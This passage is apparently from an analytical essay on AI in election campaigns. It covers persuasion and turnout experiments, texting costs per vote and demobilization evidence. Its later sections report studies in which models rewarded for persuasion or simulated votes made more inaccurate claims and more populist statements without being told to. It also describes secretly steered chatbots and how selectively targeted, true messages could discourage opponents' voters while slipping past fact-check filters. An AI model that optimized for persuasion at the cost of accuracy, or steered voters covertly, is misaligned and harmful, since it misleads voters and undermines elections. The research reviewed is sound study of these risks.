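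The experiment simulates a company secretly steering its own chatbot. The results are reassuring about that danger, at least for an instruction this restrained. Participants noticed even this mild steering. They rated the assistant as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

A campaign doesn't control ChatGPT or Claude, but it can text people using an agent that says whom it supports. Such an agent is closer to the open conversation than to the hidden arguments, so the small effect of 0.034 doesn't show that it would fail once a voter was talking to it. But participants had the open conversation as part of a paid survey, and a campaign can't make anyone reply. Velez and colleagues also expect smaller effects on polarized issues and in prominent elections. They canceled a planned follow-up survey, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 21-point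 shift would have lasted.

### What a million texts could win

In Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court race, a texting campaign covered by Wisconsin Public Radio got replies from about 10,000 of 1.1 million people, or 0.9 percent. If the conversation made 5 in every 100 of those who replied vote for the candidate when they otherwise wouldn't have, the campaign would gain about 500 votes. The assumed 5 percent is more than twice what Lin and colleagues measured in the Harris and Trump race, but a court election probably leaves more room for persuasion. If the reply rate doubled to 1.8 percent, the campaign would gain about 990 votes.

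If each opening text costs 4 cents and each conversation costs 50 cents, including the later texts and the AI, the first case costs about $49,000, or $99 per vote. The table varies the assumptions but keeps the number of people at 1.1 million.

| Reply rate | Gain among those who reply | Share that lasts | Extra votes | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 5 points | All | 495 | $99 |
| 1.8% | 5 points | All | 990 | $54 |
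| 0.9% | 2 points | All | 198 | $247 |
| 0.9% | 5 points | One-third | 165 | $297 |
| 5% | 5 points | All | 2,750 | $26 |
| 10% | 10 points | All | 11,000 | $9 |

The two high reply rates come from a vendor's estimate in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), but the vendor's own totals hardly support that estimate. Even 0.9 percent may be too high, because not every reply starts a conversation. In another AI texting campaign, according to figures vendors gave CMOtech, nearly 71,000 texts got a 2 percent response, or about 1,420 people. Nearly 14 percent of those who "engaged" donated, and there were 115 donations. If each donor gave once, only about 820 people engaged, which suggests that around 40 percent of the responses never became a real exchange.

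The totals in the table don't account for the other side's messages. If an opponent's texts won back half of these voters, the extra votes would halve and the cost per vote would double.

These totals would rarely decide a statewide race. Urban Milwaukee's *State Voters Slammed with Mostly Republican Political Texts* puts Donald Trump's 2016 margin in Wisconsin at about 24,000 votes. Taking 495 votes directly from the opponent changes the margin by 990, or about 4 percent of Trump's lead. Even the most favorable row, a change of 22,000, would fall slightly short. But George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Primaries and local races are often that close, although a campaign there has fewer people to text.

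The calculation leaves out the 99 percent who don't reply. Some of them read the opening text, and if it raised the candidate's support among them by a twentieth of a percentage point, it would add about 545 votes, more than all the conversations in the first row. No campaign could confirm an effect that small, because the sample-size formula for comparing two messages calls for almost 16 million people per group.

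The conversations are much easier to test. Once people reply, a campaign could randomly assign half of them to the persuasive agent and send the other half a polite message with a link to polling-place information. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 people in each group, so the Wisconsin program would have had enough replies if about a third of the people who replied had also answered a survey afterward. Running this test once would let a vendor replace the least certain number in the table with a measurement.

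### Field experiments on campaign contact

Political scientists have tested older forms of contact in real elections for decades, and their results give reason to doubt the 5-point assumption. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Its best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. By the last weeks of a general election, most people have chosen a side, mainly by party, and a conversation with a stranger rarely changes their choice.

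Researchers found two exceptions. Contact well before election day shifted opinions when they were measured right away, but the effect had faded by the time people voted. Campaigns had some success when a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding voters who might change their minds. Effects were also easier to find in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters can't simply follow their party.

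An AI agent could improve on those results by talking for longer than a canvasser can on a doorstep and answering more questions. But most of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found for AI over trained people came from long messages that few voters would read on a phone. AI also doesn't remove party loyalty, and its effects on candidate preference in the 2024 presidential race were small even among people paid for their attention.

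Ads can reach people without needing a reply. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from the feeds of a random group of users for the six weeks before the vote. They collaborated with Meta, which owns both platforms, and the experiment covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

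One campaign's ads may still have helped it, because the researchers removed both sides' ads at once and effects in opposite directions could have canceled out. Most presidential ads also went to a party's own supporters, often to ask for money, and had little chance of converting anyone. The experiment is better evidence about the combined effect of political ads than about what a campaign would lose by stopping its own.

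Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a capable AI had an effect of 0.034, which they note is similar to the effect of campaign ads on how favorably people view a candidate.

### How people judge AI outreach

A campaign also has to consider how people who dislike AI outreach will react to it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a campaign contact about an issue they cared about. The researchers randomly described the contact as meant either to inform or to persuade, and as coming from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

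People in both countries responded more negatively to the AI version on five of six outcomes. They found it less acceptable, saw it as a greater threat to their freedom to form their own opinions and expected it to do less good. They were also more inclined to avoid future campaign contact and had a lower opinion of the organization behind it. Describing either the human or the AI contact as persuasive had the same five effects.

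The sixth outcome, willingness to take part, showed no consistent penalty for AI. In the United Kingdom, people were less willing to take part in a persuasive contact than an informational one. On this evidence, the label "AI" may reduce goodwill toward a campaign more than it reduces replies. Even so, if 1.1 million people receive a text and 10,000 reply, a slight loss of trust among the others could cancel what the campaign gains from the conversations. By the calculation that credits the opening text with 545 votes, a negative effect of the same size would lose 545.

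But participants judged a description of an encounter that spelled out its purpose and its use of AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that most people will learn about AI campaigning through news coverage, so their design fits that situation well. It is less informative about people who only glance at a campaign text. A campaign could study their reactions by randomly varying the disclosure in its texts and comparing reply and opt-out rates.

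### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Most of the money that campaigns visibly spent on AI in 2026 went to ads. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The growth rate is so high mostly because the 2024 figure was only about $50,000. AI-generated ads accounted for less than 3 percent of all ad spending for the cycle, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

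These totals measure how campaigns made their ads, not whether software optimized them. A consultant can write a script, have AI produce the video and buy airtime in the usual way. AI saves money on production, which Republicans told Axios is one reason they use it. Hewitt and colleagues assumed that an ad costs $15,000 to make and that $200 of advertising wins a vote. On those figures, making an ad for free would save enough money to win 75 more votes. Being able to afford to make and test many more versions may be a larger benefit.

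Opinions differ on whether the AI ads worked. Some operatives warned that voters would dismiss them as "AI slop" or conclude that the people behind them were dishonest. Democrats tried to encourage that reaction. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes an ad in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, walked among television sets playing AI-generated attacks and denied their claims. Another Talarico ad carried the label "Made by humans, not AI."

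An ad may influence viewers without fooling them. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that people who see a public figure do something bad in a video may keep the negative feeling even when they recognize the video as synthetic. That is plausible, but O'Connor was describing a possibility, not a measured effect on votes. Many viewers also had no label to help them recognize synthetic videos, since more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos didn't disclose the use of AI, as Rogelberg reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

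The election results can't show whether the AI ads helped. Nearly all of them came from Republican groups, so comparing candidates who had the ads with candidates who didn't mostly means comparing Republicans with Democrats. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, so Republicans with AI ads could have done badly even if the ads helped. Comparing Republicans only with each other doesn't solve the problem, because campaigns and their allies spend most on races that are close or going badly. If candidates buy more ads because their poll numbers are falling, the ads will look harmful.

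To measure the effect of AI ads, a party would have to choose at random where to run them and where to run conventional ads at the same cost. The comparison should be with conventional ads because the party would have spent the money on some kind of advertising anyway.

### Whether reach will grow

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI can persuade people but expects it to matter less than many fear. Simon thinks making a message persuasive is easier than getting someone to pay attention to it, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. The Wisconsin reply rate and the field experiments support this view.

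The main counterargument is that these limits may loosen as AI gets cheaper and more familiar. CBS News reports that AI texting already lets campaigns talk with far more voters than their staff and volunteers can reach. A small campaign can now answer 10,000 people, which it couldn't have done before. But cheaper AI does little to get more people to reply. In the first row of the table, opening texts account for about $44,000 of the $49,000 total cost. If the conversations were free, the cost per vote would fall only from $99 to $89. Cheaper delivery would help more, until people grew tired of the extra texts.

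Chatbots that voters consult on their own could have a larger effect than campaign messages, because a person who asks ChatGPT about a candidate has started the conversation and is probably willing to read the answer. So far, people rarely use AI this way. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from the last week of September 2026, which found that about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on elections or voting and about 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7 percent of conversations concerned the midterms.

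Even a small share of conversations can involve many people. If 0.51 percent of conversations are about elections, someone who has ten conversations a week will average one about elections every 20 weeks, or about once in a long campaign. But a minority of people probably has most of these conversations. Velez and colleagues expect that minority to be the most politically engaged people, whose views are the hardest to change.

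A campaign also can't write the chatbot's answers, but it can try to influence the web pages the chatbot draws on, which marketers call generative engine optimization. Velez and colleagues didn't test this, but they think biased sources could have larger effects than the hidden instructions in their study did. An optimizing system would then write for the chatbot instead of the voter, and the campaign could measure progress by asking the chatbot about the candidate every day. That reward signal would be quick and almost free to collect, but a more favorable answer can't win votes unless voters ask the chatbot about the candidate.

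## Raising turnout and discouraging opponents

A campaign that persuades few people can still win by changing who votes. It can get more of its own supporters to vote, or discourage the opponent's supporters from voting, which political scientists call demobilization. Rewarding a system for vote share does not favor the first method over the second.

Suppose 500,000 people plan to vote for each of two candidates. If a campaign gets 5,000 more supporters to vote, its candidate wins 505,000 of 1,005,000 votes, or 50.249 percent. If 5,000 of the opponent's supporters stay home instead, the candidate wins 500,000 of 995,000 votes, or 50.251 percent. The lead is 5,000 votes either way, but it is a slightly larger share of the total when fewer people vote.

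When the reward is vote share, a leading candidate gains more from one fewer opponent voting than from one more supporter voting. If S supporters and O opponents vote, the candidate's share is S / (S + O). One more supporter raises it by about O / (S + O)², and one fewer opponent raises it by about S / (S + O)². A candidate leading 60 to 40 therefore gains about 1.5 times as much vote share from an opponent who stays home as from an additional supporter. Using the margin in votes as the reward would remove this imbalance, but keeping an opponent home would still raise the reward as much as adding a supporter.

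Converting an opponent changes the margin by two votes, while getting a supporter to vote or an opponent to stay home changes it by one. But the voter file shows only whether people voted, not whom they voted for, so a system that learned from it would be rewarded for opponents who stayed home and not for converts.

| Reward | What raises it | Effect of an opponent staying home |
|---|---|---|
| Total turnout | Getting anyone to vote | Lowers the reward |
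| Supporters' turnout | Getting likely supporters to vote | None |
| Vote share | Adding supporters, converting opponents or discouraging them | Raises the reward |

Maximizing total turnout suits a nonpartisan group, but a candidate who did this would also spend money turning out the opponent's voters. Maximizing supporters' turnout neither rewards nor penalizes messages that discourage other people from voting. The campaign has to predict who its supporters are, and some predictions will be wrong. If 90 percent of the people on its list support the candidate, 100 additional votes will include about 10 for the opponent, for a net gain of about 80.

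An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes that states pay cash grants to parties that generate more turnout than their historical average. A party could then earn money by mobilizing people, but not by keeping the other side's voters at home.

### What gets people to vote

The best-known way to raise turnout is social pressure. For *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Gerber, Green and Larimer mailed one of four letters to each of 80,000 households before Michigan's August 2006 primary. The mildest letter reminded people that voting is a civic duty. A stronger one listed the household's own voting record and raised turnout by 4.8 percentage points. The strongest also listed the neighbors' records and promised an updated list after the election, and it raised turnout by 8.1 points.

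Many households that were mailed their neighbors' voting records phoned to ask for no more mail, according to J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials of social programs. A system rewarded for turnout would find such a letter quickly, because an 8.1-point effect can be detected with about 500 people per group, but its reward wouldn't reflect the anger the letter caused. A candidate's campaign would have to consider that anger, since some of those people might vote for the opponent.

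Text messages raise turnout much less. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) describes an experiment with about 7.1 million people during the 2018 midterms. Researchers working with the nonprofit Vote.org randomly chose who would get texts and checked the voter files afterward. The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 votes per 1,000 people.

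In 13 states, the researchers also varied whether the texts mentioned early voting, election day or both. Texts that only urged people to vote early led them to vote sooner but didn't increase turnout. A system that uses the daily lists of returned early ballots as its reward would learn to send these texts even though they add no votes.

The most effective texts appealed to social motives for voting. One message in VoteAmerica's *2018 cold SMS overview* thanked people for being registered and reminded them that their voting record is public, a mild version of the Michigan letters. It raised turnout by 0.28 percentage points in a test among people who had requested a mail ballot. Across all the messages sent to that group, each additional vote cost about $75.

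Other kinds of impersonal contact have similarly small effects. Kling and Stratmann found that automated partisan phone calls in 2014 produced three more votes per 1,000 people called. Text reminders in Finland raised turnout among 18- to 29-year-olds by about 0.9 percentage points, according to *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?* (2024). Vote Forward's *2025 Results* estimates that letters sent before Pennsylvania's Supreme Court election raised turnout by 0.3 to 0.5 points, and finds early signs that voters get used to such letters. If AI makes such contact cheap enough that every campaign does more of it, these effects may shrink further.

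### Whether AI conversations raise turnout

No published experiment appears to have tested whether conversations with a language model change recorded turnout. The closest is *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020), which tested Resistbot, an older and simpler chatbot that people used to contact elected officials. Reminding Resistbot's users to vote and telling them where and when to do so raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. That is seven times the effect of the 2018 texts, but its users had chosen to use the chatbot, so they were probably more receptive than strangers. The message was also more like a reminder than a conversation.

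Experiments with newer chatbots have relied on what people say about voting. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) studied 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas and found that those who used the chatbot reported stronger intentions to vote. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californians either a chatbot or a conventional digital guide to the 2024 ballot measures and found no clear difference in self-reported turnout. Because both groups had a guide, this result suggests only that the chatbot had little effect on turnout beyond that of a conventional guide.

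The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some reason to expect an effect on turnout, since the additional signatures came mostly from sympathizers, the kind of people a turnout drive contacts. The most effective single strategy, having people plan when and how they would act, raised signing by 21.2 points. Turnout campaigns have used this technique for years. But participants could sign a petition as soon as the conversation ended, while voters have to follow through days or weeks later.

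Researchers could resolve much of the uncertainty about a texting agent's effect on turnout with the same randomized test they would use to measure its persuasiveness. The control group would get a plain reminder to vote, and researchers would check the voter file instead of running a survey. With 10,000 participants, the test could reliably detect a difference in turnout of about 2.8 percentage points between the groups.

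### A chatbot that informs without steering

Chatbots may increase people's political knowledge more than their turnout. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments by Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and colleagues. The participants were nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party affiliation, most of whom took part close to the 2024 US election. The researchers built a voting-advice chatbot that asked people what they cared about and explained where the parties stood. They designed it to be neutral and to base its answers on party platforms, speeches and voter guides.

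Participants' knowledge of the parties' positions improved by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and by about 4 points on others. The chatbot had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. Sevi suggests that polarization may have discouraged young Americans from taking a side even after they learned more. She plans to try the tool in Canadian high schools.

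A system rewarded for vote share would rate this chatbot a failure, even though it did what its designers wanted. A system rewarded for turnout might rate it slightly higher. *The "opinion matching effect" (OME)* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which older voting-advice questionnaires increased turnout. However, Sevi points out that such tools tend to attract people who are already well informed, many of whom would have voted anyway.

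### One ad campaign with opposite effects on turnout

Partisan ads can raise turnout on one side and lower it on the other. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports on an $8.9 million program by Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit. For eight months before the 2020 presidential election, Acronym ran online ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states, while withholding them from a random control group. People whom the platforms could identify and reach got an average of 754 ad impressions. The researchers then compared turnout between the two groups, which totaled 1,999,282 people.

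The ads had no detectable effect on turnout overall. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people a statistical model predicted to lean toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among predicted Trump leaners, though the fall could have been chance. The 0.7-point difference between the two effects was statistically significant (P = 0.036), but the plausible range runs from about zero to 1.4 points. Aggarwal and colleagues decided to compare people by predicted Trump support only after seeing early-voting data, though before getting the final turnout records.

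The effect was expensive. Acronym spent about $2.68 per eligible voter, so ads for 100,000 Biden leaners and 100,000 Trump leaners would cost about $536,000. The estimates imply 400 more voters in the first group and 300 fewer in the second, or about $765 per vote added or removed. That figure doesn't count people the ads persuaded to switch candidates, though persuading them was the program's main purpose.

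Some Trump leaners may have stayed home because the ads lowered their opinion of Trump, or because they lost enthusiasm without changing their opinion. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a system rewarded for vote share would be rewarded for the drop in their turnout, even if nobody had told it to discourage voting. A system rewarded for total turnout would have received almost no signal, because a rise among other voters nearly canceled out the drop.

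### Evidence on deliberate demobilization

In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Digital vote suppression efforts are targeting marginalized groups, report warns*, Young Mie Kim, a professor of journalism, argues that persuading people is hard but that it's "easy to suppress turnout if you target people who are marginalized". *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* provides the main evidence for an effect on turnout. In that study, Kim and three colleagues had participants install software that recorded the ads they saw during the last six weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, and matched the participants to voting records.

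The researchers looked for Facebook ads that urged an election boycott, gave deceptive information about voting, promoted a third-party candidate or attacked the candidate from the viewer's own side. Nonwhite people in mostly nonwhite counties of battleground states saw the most of these ads. The researchers weighted people who saw at least one such ad and people who saw none to match on 35 characteristics, including race, party and past voting. Of those who saw such an ad, 65.9 percent voted, compared with 67.8 percent of those who saw none.

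Nobody assigned these ads at random. Kim and colleagues argue that people can't choose which ads they see, but advertisers and Facebook's delivery algorithm do select who sees them. If that selection favored people who were already less likely to vote, in ways the 35 characteristics missed, the exposed group would have voted less even if the ads had no effect. A check using 2012 turnout, which the ads couldn't have affected, gave little sign of this. But the exposed group's turnout didn't differ significantly from that of people who saw only other political ads, or from that of people who saw no political ads. Splitting the comparison group makes real differences harder to detect, so these results weaken the case that the ads lowered turnout but don't refute it.

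Two published figures are easy to misread. The estimate of 4.7 million lost votes is about 1.9 percent of the entire voting-age population, so it assumes that every adult saw the ads. The 14.2 percent drop in the targeted group comes from comparing nonwhite people who saw the ads with white people elsewhere who didn't, and turnout in those groups would probably have differed even without the ads.

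An effect of 1.9 points would also be about six times the drop that Aggarwal and colleagues estimated among Trump leaners after eight months of ads. An ad that tells people not to vote may work better than one that attacks their candidate, but the gap is large enough that the 1.9-point figure should be treated with caution. Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads changed turnout enough to decide the 2016 election. There is even less evidence on AI, and the chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested didn't detectably lower opponents' stated chance of voting.

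There is better evidence that a campaign has sorted voters with the aim of keeping some of them from voting. *Trump campaign strategy to deter millions of Black Americans from voting*, by Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues, describes the Trump campaign's 2016 database, which they obtained for Britain's Channel 4 News. An algorithm had divided millions of people in 16 states into eight audiences for online ads. One audience was called "Deterrence", and the campaign's chief data scientist later described it as people the campaign hoped wouldn't vote. It included 3.5 million Black Americans. In Georgia, Black people made up 32 percent of the population but 61 percent of this audience.

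The campaign dismissed the report as "fake news", and an aide who had handled its data said the material went unused, according to The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020). Rabkin and colleagues also found a document in which Cambridge Analytica, the campaign's data firm, described spending $55,000 in Georgia to show Black voters a video of Hillary Clinton talking about "super predators". But Facebook had no public ad library in 2016, so outsiders can't establish which ads people in the category saw. Black turnout fell that year, but 2016 was also the first presidential election since 2004 without Barack Obama on the ballot.

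### What a filter for falsehood would miss

If a campaign tried to prevent demobilization by having software check every message for false claims, the software would reliably catch only one of the four types of ad that Kim and colleagues studied.

| Type | Example | Would a fact-check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | "Avoid the line. Vote from home." | Yes |
| Boycott | No candidate represents you, so don't vote | No, it is an opinion |
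| Third-party promotion | "Vote Stein" | No |
| Attack on the viewer's own candidate | Real footage of an unpopular remark | Only if the ad misrepresents it |

Wrong dates and polling places are easy to check against official information. The other three types are generally lawful for an American campaign, although laws on voter intimidation and robocalls prohibit some ways of discouraging people. Some messages contain no claim to check, such as the phone calls on election day in 2020 that told voters in battleground states to "stay safe, stay home".

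A message can also be harmless except for its timing and audience. Kim (2018) describes two Russian ads aimed at people interested in Black history and civil rights. The first, from October 18, 2016, was about the world's largest afro. The second, from November 3, told them to vote for Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate. Kim thinks the operation may have used nonpolitical ads to find and engage an audience, then discouraged that audience from backing Clinton as the election approached.

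Accurate information can also discourage voting when it is sent selectively. A text saying that the wait at a polling place is two hours is a public service if everyone in the precinct gets it, but a way to keep the opponent's likely supporters home if only they get it. A system rewarded for vote share could learn to target the text this way just from data showing that predicted opponents voted less often after receiving such texts.

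To catch this, an auditor would have to compare the messages people received with the candidates they were likely to support. Detecting the effect from turnout records would be much harder, because reliably detecting a 0.3-point drop takes about 436,000 people per group.

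## What a model learns when persuasion is the reward, and what restrains it

A campaign can end up with a system that misleads voters without asking for one, because the system's reward may not depend on accuracy, as with Clogger. Researchers have optimized models for persuasion with real and simulated audiences and recorded how else the models changed.

### A reward model trained on real conversations

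The largest of these experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, included 76,977 British participants, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers wanted to know how much more persuasive a model becomes when past results guide its replies. They built a reward model, which is a model that predicts how well a message will score, and used it in four steps:

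1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which an AI had tried to persuade people, along with how each person's attitude changed.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the software sent the one with the highest score.

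Only the reward model learned from this, so the researchers could attach it to closed persuading models that they could not fine-tune.

| Persuading models | Effect without the reward model | Added by the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Open models (two sizes of Llama 3.1) | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Closed models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok 3) | 9.8 points | 0.6 points |

The smaller Llama, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. A campaign could run the smaller Llama on a modest computer.

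A formula for selection helps explain why the closed models gained less. Suppose the true persuasiveness of a model's drafts has a standard deviation of s, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with it. Sending the best-scoring of 12 drafts gains about 1.63 × r × s over sending one at random. With 20 drafts the multiplier rises only to 1.87, so drafting more replies soon stops helping much. If the drafts are all alike, s is small and even an excellent reward model adds little. The researchers suggest that this happened with the closed models, whose developers had already trained them to answer consistently.

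The researchers also fine-tuned the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues, but this had less effect, adding 0.3 points, which could have been chance. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports roughly the reverse. In that experiment with 835 Americans, fine-tuning a small Llama on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and further training on pairs of winning and losing arguments added only 0.03.

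The conflict is weaker than it looks. The 0.30 improvement was over a weak baseline, a model trained only on conspiracy websites. With about 167 people per group, the 0.03 figure has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. GPT-4's texts also did no better than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with most other experiments and suggests that this one was not very sensitive.

Collecting the data for a reward model would be expensive but feasible. At $2.50 per person, the price of an ad test, 56,283 conversations would cost about $141,000, though nine minutes of someone's time probably costs more than $2.50. A vendor could spread the cost over many clients. Choosing a different model might increase persuasion as much as using a reward model. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed mainly in their developer's later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, a larger gap than the reward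 model produced.

### The fall in accuracy

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. To test the ratings, they had two professional fact-checkers rate 198 of the messages, and the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 percent did.

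Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 percentage points |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive dialogues | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 percentage points |
| Using the March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 points | −12.5 percentage points |

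Instructions had a similar effect. Telling models to rely on facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. But when the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

The researchers also estimated how persuasive a campaign's system could be if it combined the best model, instructions and training. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average persuasive conversation had 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate.

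A person talking with the optimized system would hear about 16 accurate claims instead of 5, and about 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1. Roughly 35 percent of the additional claims would be wrong. Whether that leaves the person better informed depends on which claims they remember.

The falsehoods don't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama to use fabricated information, its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which could have been chance. This test was weak, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive. Both results suggest that inaccuracy is mostly a byproduct of making many claims. If so, a campaign could remove much of it and lose little persuasiveness.

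### How falsehood emerges without anyone asking for it

A model that has to produce 25 claims in favor of a policy instead of 5 will probably use the well-known ones first. It then has to use obscure statistics and studies, which language models are more likely to get wrong. If the reward favors long lists of claims, it will also reinforce these errors, even though no individual error makes the message more persuasive.

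Selecting the best-scoring draft can add to the problem when a false claim does make a reply look stronger. Suppose one draft in ten contains an invented statistic, which raises its score by half a standard deviation. If the software always sends the best-scoring of 12 drafts, about 19 percent of its replies will contain an invented statistic, even though nobody told it to prefer false drafts and the reward model has no information about what is true. The measured drop of 2.2 percentage points suggests that the real advantage of a false draft was much smaller than in this example.

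If voters rejected false claims, the model would earn less reward for making them, but few people check statistics in the middle of a text conversation. A survey taken right afterward would measure the persuasion without detecting the false claims. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because a model trained to raise the survey score could become less accurate as its score improves.

### Moloch's Bargain

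El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to compete for votes would push it toward falsehood. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write campaign statements from the biographies of real congressional candidates.

For each of 1,024 biographies, the model reasoned about the task and wrote a statement, then did so again. GPT-4o-mini played 20 voters, each of whom commented on the two statements and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns from the statement that most voters chose, and the software throws the other away. The training minimizes this quantity, called a loss:

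L₁ = −E[log π(m* | a)]

Here a is the biography, m* is the winning statement together with the reasoning before it, and π(m* | a) is the probability that the model writes m* when given a. E is the average over all biographies. The loss falls as winning statements become more probable, so training shifts the model toward writing statements like them.

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the voters said:

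L₂ = L₁ − λ E[Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

Each tᵢ is one voter's comment on the two statements, m₁ and m₂, and the sum covers all 20 voters. λ is the weight given to the comments, which El and Zou set to 1. The comments are meant to help the model learn which part of a statement worked, because votes show only which statement won.

They then tested the models on 1,024 other candidates and had GPT-4o flag statements for disinformation and populism.

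| Model and training | Gain in simulated vote share | Flagged for disinformation | Flagged for populism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | | 5.70% | 26.69% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | 6.97% | 30.01% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 3.0 points | 7.23% | 29.87% |
| Llama, untrained | | 5.08% | 23.02% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.2 points | 6.41% | 24.45% |
| Llama, text feedback | 4.9 points | 6.41% | 24.97% |

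The paper's abstract reports that a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from two different models. The vote gain is from Llama with text feedback, while the two increases are from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. Llama's own increases were 26.2 percent for disinformation and 8.5 percent for populism, so the abstract understates the rise in disinformation that came with the 4.9 percent gain and overstates the rise in populism.

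A bigger problem is that GPT-4o flagged as disinformation any number or statistic that wasn't in the instructions and biography the model had received. This test would count true figures from elsewhere and miss lies that contained no numbers. The increase is also small in absolute terms. Qwen's flagged statements rose from about 58 to 71 out of 1,024, a difference of 1.3 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.1 if the statements are independent. El and Zou ran the flagging three times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of GPT-4o's inconsistency but not the random variation in what Qwen wrote.

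The simulated voters also didn't much resemble real ones. El and Zou took their personalities from a collection of character profiles that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. They repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With this second audience, the average change in disinformation was zero, but populism rose again for both models and both training methods, by 14 to 25 percent.

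Only the sales version of the experiment included real people, so the experiment has no human data on campaign statements. Participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. The comparisons came from 38 people who each judged about two dozen products, so they are less conclusive than 925 independent opinions would be. El and Zou also point out that real people have outside knowledge and may punish fabrication.

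The rise in populist language holds up despite these objections, at least in simulation. In one of El and Zou's examples, the statement from before training called the candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while those from after training warned of the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. Whether this is misalignment is debatable, since GPT-4o also flagged phrases such as "fight for the people", which honest politicians use every day. But it does show that rewarding votes can change a candidate's tone without anyone at the campaign choosing the change, even when the model is instructed throughout to stay faithful to the candidate's biography. Fine-tuning took only an hour or two on one processor.

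### Manipulating only the people who reward it

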